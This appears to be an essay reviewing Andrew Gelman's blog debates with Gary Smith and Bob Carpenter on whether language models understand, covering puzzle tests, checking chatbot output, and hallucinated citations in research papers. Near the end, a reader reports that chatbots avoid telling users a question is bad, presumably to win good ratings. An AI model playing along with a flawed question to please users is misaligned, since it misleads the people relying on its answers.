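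The comparison with students is older than ChatGPT. In *The Automatic C* (2022), Thomas Basbøll, who writes about the teaching of writing, quoted Gelman on how closely a machine-written essay resembled something "a real student would write". *Retroactively Validated Hype* also lists an August 2022 post by Gelman called "From chatbots and understanding to appliance repair and statistical practice". More recently, Gelman made the reverse comparison in *Uncanny academic valley*, where he reread a 2012 exchange between the psychologist Tim Smits and the food researcher Brian Wansink and called Wansink a "proto-chatbot".

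Gelman gave his fullest account in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had argued that a program must understand a text to become really good at predicting the next word, so training it to predict forces it to understand. Gelman offered himself as a counterexample. When a colleague describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds Gelman of another one and he talks about that, often helpfully. From time to time he has to "flip the switch" and reason carefully. He compared the two states to jogging and running, and said he could do a lot of useful jogging with only a shallow understanding of the problem.

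A reader replied that Hinton meant that some words are hard to predict without careful thought, so a program that keeps reducing its errors will have to learn whatever kind of thought helps. Gelman answered that no program could literally be really good at predicting the next word, because there are too many possibilities. He agreed that the models had moved past surface statistics and picked up facts about the world, but he didn't think this implied understanding. The reader's interpretation of Hinton is probably the better one. Still, Hinton's "forcing" is a strong word, since a program can also reduce its errors by learning shortcuts.

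Carpenter's reply in the same discussion is harder to answer. He cited the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who held that people work through a chain of reasoning when they learn something and later use the result as a quick association. If Simon was right, Gelman's free association draws on years of mathematics and simulation. His example would then show that someone who understands statistics can talk about it without much thought, but not that someone who never understood it could do the same.

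Another reader supplied a good example of autopilot. In a well-known riddle with three switches and one bulb, the solution is to leave a switch on long enough to warm the bulb. The reader's version had only two switches, one of which worked the light, so flipping one and looking was enough. When someone else in the discussion tried it on GPT-3.5, the chatbot advised leaving the first switch on for a few minutes, turning it off, turning on the second and feeling the bulb. It also explained what to conclude if neither switch worked, although one of them had to under the terms of the riddle.

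### Smith and Carpenter on understanding

Smith draws a stronger conclusion than Gelman. He thinks language models understand nothing because they do not know how words relate to the real world, a view he has held since his 2022 dispute with Agüera y Arcas over LaMDA. In Salon (2023) he described ChatGPT's prose as grammatically correct, verbose and "devoid of any understanding of the question or its answer". In Mind Matters (2022) he compared such programs to Nigel Richards, who has won several French-language Scrabble championships without knowing what the words mean.

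Richards shows that a person can be very skilled with words without knowing their meanings. But a Scrabble player needs to know only which words are valid, while a chatbot that corrects a statistical model has to produce something that fits the problem. Smith accepts that human trainers will improve the models a little, but he doesn't think correcting the models' mistakes gives them the ability to reason. This makes his view hard to test, since he can attribute a correct answer to the trainers.

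Carpenter holds nearly the opposite view, which Gelman presented in May 2023 in *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent*. Carpenter thinks language is "AI complete", meaning that a program must be intelligent to be good at it, because language is about the world and its context. He did not claim that ChatGPT was equivalent to a human, and he named its lack of longer-term memory as a limitation. But he argued that any definition of intelligence strict enough to exclude ChatGPT would either exclude people too or reserve the word for "human meat".

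Gelman was puzzled by the more basic question of how a program that writes one word at a time could produce a sonnet. Carpenter compared the process to going to work. People choose a general way of getting there without planning every step, and each step prompts the next. Aki Vehtari, a statistician who works with Gelman, pointed out that there are already "a few zillion sonnets" on the internet. Gelman said he still didn't see how the program selected which information to use, but would accept for now that it worked, as drivers do with cars.

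In his April 2024 post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, Carpenter argues that people keep raising the standard for what counts as intelligence. He doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said a player could be good at chess without being intelligent, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, chess became "just a game". The same thing happened with the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

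One of his examples is a 2021 magazine article that listed things AI couldn't do. In one of its problems, a man orders a steak and leaves a big tip, and the reader has to say what he ate. Carpenter reported that GPT-4 mostly got such problems right. He added that "a steak" doesn't follow logically, because the man could have sent it back and ordered fish.

This is a fair complaint about critics who drop a test once a machine passes it. It answers Smith's tic-tac-toe question less well, because that question was always easy for people. Carpenter had already conceded in 2023 that ChatGPT was weak at long chains of logical reasoning, but the tic-tac-toe question requires only a very short chain.

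In *Generate but verify* (2025), Gelman tried to reconcile Smith's and Carpenter's views. Smith had written that people who know the answer don't need a language model and people who don't know it can't trust one. Carpenter disagreed, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. He can never remember the exact commands for a plot, but he can see whether the plot is right. The same is true of Connections, where most players can confirm a solution they couldn't find. Gelman concluded that chatbots are "good at generating and bad at verifying", and that problems start when people don't verify the output.

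That formula fits the four chatbots, which gave plenty of advice about rotation without checking whether the rotation mattered, but it is too simple as a general rule. A reader who uses language models to compare documents reported that the models typically find all the errors he plants as a test, plus a few that several rounds of human review had missed. Gelman wrote in the same post that unthinking, chatbot-style replies would never be "a creative solution to a new problem". A few months later, another reader pointed him to the mathematician Terence Tao's record of AI contributions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of which had been open for decades.

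### Was it a fair test?

Some readers thought Smith's wording had misled the chatbots. One argued that developers train chatbots to be helpful, so they will play along with a trick question, and that Smith had presented his as a playful exploration of a new game. Gelman didn't see anything playful in the words "I'd like to discuss a new version of tic-tac-toe". He added that playing along was the point of the example, because many people credit chatbots with an understanding they don't have.

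The wording does matter, though, because Smith called the game new and then asked which direction was better, which implies a difference. Nathan Brixius, another reader, first got similar answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. He then asked it for a combination that would win in the original game but not in the rotated one. It worked through the cases correctly in both directions. When he asked whether it still thought the games were different, it called them "essentially identical" mathematically and strategically, but still said there was a subtle difference in "cognitive load".

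So o3-mini could carry out the check but didn't until someone asked. This supports Gelman's idea of intelligence as an activity more than Smith's claim that the models understand nothing, although Brixius had to think of the check himself.

Other readers got better answers straight away. For a different user, o3-mini wrote that there was "really no strategic difference" and explained the symmetry, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that experts would find neither rotation harder. Gelman was impressed, but he had objections. o3-mini had added that the rotated board might confuse newcomers or give the game "a fresh aesthetic", and Claude had called the choice of direction "purely aesthetic". Gelman pointed out that there is no aesthetic change. He is right about a blank grid, and the mistake suggests that the models relied on general statements about symmetry without applying them to how the board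 looks. He also objected to Claude's phrase "functionally identical to regular tic-tac-toe" because the game simply is regular tic-tac-toe, but that seems like a quibble.

When Smith repeated the test in August 2025, a reader suspected that he had used the weaker version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT offered by default. The reader tried the stronger version, which answered after 27 seconds that the turned board looked exactly the same, though its answers about other interpretations of the game were still somewhat confused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 replied to a similar prompt that the rotation gave "exactly the same game". Both prompts were easier than Smith's, because one specified that the turn came before play started and the other described the game as just like ordinary tic-tac-toe.

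Results on the chess puzzle followed a similar pattern in 2026. One reader reported that GPT-5.2's thinking version spotted the trick immediately. Another found that the fast version of Gemini 3 "failed miserably", while its thinking version recognised the mistake when asked to repeat the exercise. Extra steps before answering evidently help, but they don't guarantee a correct answer, since o1 was a reasoning model too. The second reader also noted that the results might have been contaminated, since the puzzle and its solution were online by then.

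Nobody in these discussions gave the puzzles to a group of people for comparison. Dale, a frequent commenter, objected that examples of AI mistakes are of little use without a human comparison, because people make foolish mistakes too. Gelman's own comparisons strengthen this objection. If an inattentive professor might give the same answer as o1, the answer alone can't show whether its source lacks understanding or just isn't using it.

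Gelman told Dale in August 2025 that he posted such examples to find out what chatbots can and can't do. He had already said in his post about Hinton that he wasn't trying to prove that machines can't think. He wrote that the programs were impressive and that his frustration was with "the unrealistic expectations people bring to them". In *“AI” as shorthand for turning off our brains* (2024), he had used "AI" to mean the attitude of people who idealise a program so much that they stop thinking. His examples included drivers who stop paying attention in self-driving mode, people who send out a chatbot's memo without reading it, and researchers who run a standard statistical analysis without checking whether the numbers make sense.

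If expectations are the problem, the objection about weaker models is less convincing, because the version that matters most is the one most people use. In August 2025, free ChatGPT users usually got the weaker one.

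## How did Gelman's assessment change as the models improved?

Since January 2022, Gelman has substantially changed his mind about what chatbots are useful for, but much less about what their fluency proves. At first he laughed at GPT-3's answers, expected AI programs to improve, and thought people with questions should use a search engine. By February 2025 he was defending chatbots as tools for experts, in reply to Smith, whose criticism of AI he had shared with his readers for years.

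Gelman's January 2026 post, *Retroactively Validated Hype*, lists those earlier posts. The list starts in June 2021, before the dispute over LaMDA, with an item on AI's failure to revolutionise radiology. It also includes *AI as Wiley E. Coyote, and a funny thing about Worstfish* (June 2023) and *More red meat for you AI skeptics out there* (May 2024). The 2024 title addresses the sceptics as "you", which suggests that Gelman didn't count himself among them. In August 2023 he published Carpenter's praise of GPT-4. His own comments from these years fall between Smith's and Carpenter's. In 2023 he granted that the models had picked up facts about the world but didn't think this implied understanding, and by 2024 he was complaining mostly about people who stop thinking when they use AI.

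### Experts who can check

In *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, Gelman responded to Smith's maxim that people who know the answer don't need a language model and people who don't know it can't trust one. He called this literally true but worried that readers would conclude that the models were useless. Experts, he wrote, are "in between the two extreme states", because they don't know the answer but can test a proposed one by running the code or looking it up. Gelman conceded too much in calling the maxim literally true, since someone who has checked an answer can trust it without having known it beforehand.

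Some arithmetic shows how much the checking matters. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability p, and its user accepts every right answer but overlooks a wrong one with probability m. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If the model is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a novice who can't spot any errors (m = 1) ends up with 20% wrong answers, while an expert who overlooks one error in ten ends up with about 2.4%. If a better model is right 95% of the time and the expert stops checking, the expert's share of wrong answers rises to 5%, about twice what it was with the worse model.

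In a comment on Gelman's post, Dale, the frequent commenter, described how hard checking can be. He had asked DeepSeek to compare the present values of two streams of income, and it used a shortcut formula that was wrong for the problem. Dale knew the right formula but misplaced a parenthesis when he typed it, which prolonged the argument. After that was resolved, DeepSeek confirmed the new answer by calculating the value year by year, without being asked. Dale was impressed, since few of his students would have thought of doing that, but he was also worried because DeepSeek's explanations had been just as detailed and convincing when they were wrong.

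Carpenter attacked the maxim more directly in August 2025, when he said that he can check a plotting command much more easily than he can remember it. He compared this to the distinction between P and NP in computer science. Roughly, a problem is in P if a program can solve it in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size, and in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. When a chatbot guesses well, its user can check the answer instead of searching for it.

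The comparison works best where output can be checked quickly and conclusively. That is nearly true of a plot, but often not of a statistical model. GPT-4 gave Price programs that ran but fitted the wrong model, and he had to know what the forecasts should look like to notice the error.

Gelman found Carpenter's distinction interesting and guessed that many of the problems with chatbots came from people who generated text and didn't verify it. His example was a report from the US Department of Health and Human Services that contained fake references. He compared chatbots to Google, which is also useful until someone assumes that every result is accurate. He thought a chatbot's convincing conversation encourages that assumption. A reader objected that a search result at least shows whose page it is, so people can trust the Mayo Clinic more than a stranger. That is a real difference, and asking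 a chatbot for its sources helps only if the user opens them.

In the same discussion, Gelman complained about unrealistic expectations and gave the example of somebody who was frustrated with a chatbot's faulty pictures. He thought it would be more appropriate to be impressed by what the program could do. Another reader replied that the person had needed a particular picture, and that companies advertise their chatbots as able to make one. This seems fair, since users get many of their unrealistic expectations from the companies.

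### When nobody checks

In January 2026 the blog returned to the subject of fake references. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist and co-blogger, discussed an analysis of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 53 accepted papers had one or more hallucinated references. Hullman called a reference hallucinated if an average reader can't trace it to a real paper in a reasonable time, which excludes minor slips.

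The conference's board replied that even if "1.1% of the papers have one or more incorrect references" because of language models, their content is not necessarily invalid. The board did not confirm the figure, though 53 papers would be 1.1% of about 4,800. Hullman thought the board was signalling tolerance. Authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims, she argued, so a conference should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, even if the mistake was honest. A friend of hers had made such a mistake after giving a model a full and correct set of citations and asking it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend among its authors.

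Gelman agreed with Hullman in the comments, but he understood how such errors happen. One of his own most influential papers had a major error in its second sentence, introduced during copy editing, that he and his coauthor failed to catch. He advised authors to ask a program for a list of suggested changes and enter them one at a time, instead of accepting a new version of the text. He wrote that researchers who think the errors don't matter reveal "that they don't see their own research as being serious".

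He also didn't want to check authors' references for them. When a commenter wrote that only "the laziest or unskilled users" should still have trouble with fake references, Gelman took "users" to mean people reading papers. He replied that this would be like having to check every $10 bill for counterfeits. The commenter had meant the authors, and Gelman apologised.

Larger counts suggest that many authors don't check their references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 rate. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao,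 Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references from several fields and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. The increases in both studies came as language models spread, which suggests that the models are responsible, but the counts don't show how any particular reference got into a paper.

Publishers have been more lenient than Hullman would like. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the publisher doesn't automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct, because the definition of misconduct includes intent.

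*Zombie citations* (November 2026) mentions a concern about "AI slop polluting the scholarly literature" and tries a different way of looking for bad citations. Gelman looked up the six works that cite one of his own papers, a joke about using surveys to estimate zombie outbreaks. Five got it basically right. The sixth cited it for his estimate that a vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive, and he guessed that its author had copied the wrong line from his list of publications. That gave him a pre-AI error rate of 1/6.

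With one error in six, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from less than 1% to 64%. The method also misses the references that worried Hullman, since a search that starts from a real paper won't find citations of papers that don't exist. But his example shows that people cited carelessly before they had chatbots, so a bad reference in a recent paper may not come from a language model.

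### False in one year, true in the next

*Retroactively Validated Hype* explains how Gelman could enjoy Smith's examples and still expect the models to improve. In year T, people at a company such as Google claim that their AI can do X, and Smith or somebody else publishes an example showing that it can't. The company's many smart people then work on the problem. Gelman expects them to go beyond correcting that one answer and program something more general that gives the model "something closer to understanding". In year T + 1 the AI can do X, or something like it, so the hype has come true after the fact.

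The twelve questions fit this pattern well, since GPT-3 failed several of them in 2022 and ChatGPT answered them sensibly a year later. Carpenter wondered whether the post was accusing him of hype too. Gelman said he had done the opposite and used Carpenter's writing as an example of "AI non-hype".

He contrasted this with hype in psychology and business. Subliminal smiley faces were supposed to shift attitudes on immigration by 18 percentage points, and attractive parents were supposed to be 26% more likely to have daughters. Theranos was supposed to revolutionize blood testing, and the Hyperloop was supposed to carry people through tubes very fast. Gelman complained that these things never worked, or didn't work as advertised, and that people kept them going with unrealistic assumptions, bad statistics, uncritical promotion and sometimes lies.

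A company can change its program to make a claim about it true, but no engineer can do that for the psychology claim about smiley faces, which concerns how people already behave. Theranos is harder to distinguish from the AI companies, because its engineers were also trying to improve a product. The only difference is that AI companies have a record of catching up with their claims.

Gelman does not specify how long the delay can be. In January 2022 he had been amazed that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1970 that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Progress half a century later does not validate that forecast. The words "or something like it" make the argument even less precise. A claim that comes true in year T + 1 also does not help someone who relied on it in year T. Gelman acknowledged this danger in the comments,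 where he took Smith's point to be that hype can lead people to make bad financial or medical decisions using AI.

Several readers doubted that the fixes were general. One thought that whenever a critic finds a glitch, the companies produce a lot of data to teach the model to avoid it. Another asked whether the models had come any closer to understanding or only got better at making users feel they were talking to a human. Gelman didn't reply to this, but other readers did. One pointed out that nobody can go into a model with billions of parameters and edit a single answer. Another wrote that developers can give the model more training with human feedback or add hidden instructions to the conversation. When the doubter said these still sounded like patches, the reply was that further training always has effects elsewhere, "like trying to press flat a bumpy sheet of metal".

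So training a model to correct one error also affects its answers to other questions, and it may make some worse as well as improve others. Changing the question slightly is the way to find out, as a reader did more or less by accident when asking Gemini 3 Pro about the rotated tic-tac-toe board. Gemini's reply was right that a turn before the game makes no difference, but wrong that "the complexity explodes" if the board turns after every move. Those turns make no difference for the same reason, since the marks turn with the board and every line of three remains a line of three.

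The post's evidence was already out of date when Gelman published it. The chess and tic-tac-toe answers came from o1, which one reader called ancient by the standards of the field, and newer models were already doing better. Gelman probably wrote most of the post about a year before he published it, since the list of Smith's items ends in January 2025 and he introduced the chess puzzle with the words "Most recently".

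Not all readers agreed that the models were still improving. One quoted an *IEEE Spectrum* article whose author thought AI coding assistants had got worse during 2025. A task that would take him perhaps ten hours without them used to take five with their help, but now often took seven or eight.

### The models of 2026

By November 2026, Carpenter was designing apps as a hobby and letting language models build them. In *Blokjutsu* (2026) he introduced an open-source Mac program that generates and edits images. He had made it partly to see what Claude Opus 5.5 could do.

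The reader who told Gelman about AI's work on Erdős's problems pointed out that there is no need to trust the model when a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify it. The same reader had seen these models produce blatantly false statements about simple text or numbers, and thought that most everyday problems were probably more like the chess puzzle than a proof.

Another reader wrote that chatbots are very unwilling to tell users that a question is a bad one, presumably because users give such answers poor ratings. The reader predicted that most models would still do badly at this in year T + 1 unless explicitly asked to challenge the question. Someone else gave an example, having asked Gemini how Ultimate Frisbee would change if the players used a discus. Gemini said that two kilograms of metal are harder to throw and catch than 175 grams of plastic, but it went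 on to discuss tactics without saying that the game would be impossible.

In August 2025 Gelman described chatbots generating text and humans verifying it. By late 2026 the models could do some of the verifying too. That November Hullman wrote in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* that the best models find errors that authors and their colleagues miss, and that she now runs every paper through an AI checking tool before sending it out. But she said strong models can still miss major errors when nobody tells them where to look. She objected to reviewers passing on chatbot criticism they can't verify themselves, but she thought AI could improve a review when its suggestions fell within the reviewer's expertise. Gelman had said nearly the same about experts in February 2025.

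Gelman's posts from November 2026 give little sign that he works with chatbots in this way. For a two-part post on measurement error, he adjusted a model's parameters by hand, wrote a Stan program that failed, and rewrote it until it gave a tolerable fit. He didn't mention asking a chatbot, though he may have. A reader later sent him code that used an existing R package for the problem, and Gelman said he hadn't thought of that. A chatbot might have suggested the package at the start. But he had written that "I learn a lot from these little examples", which is a good reason for a statistician to do some of the work himself.
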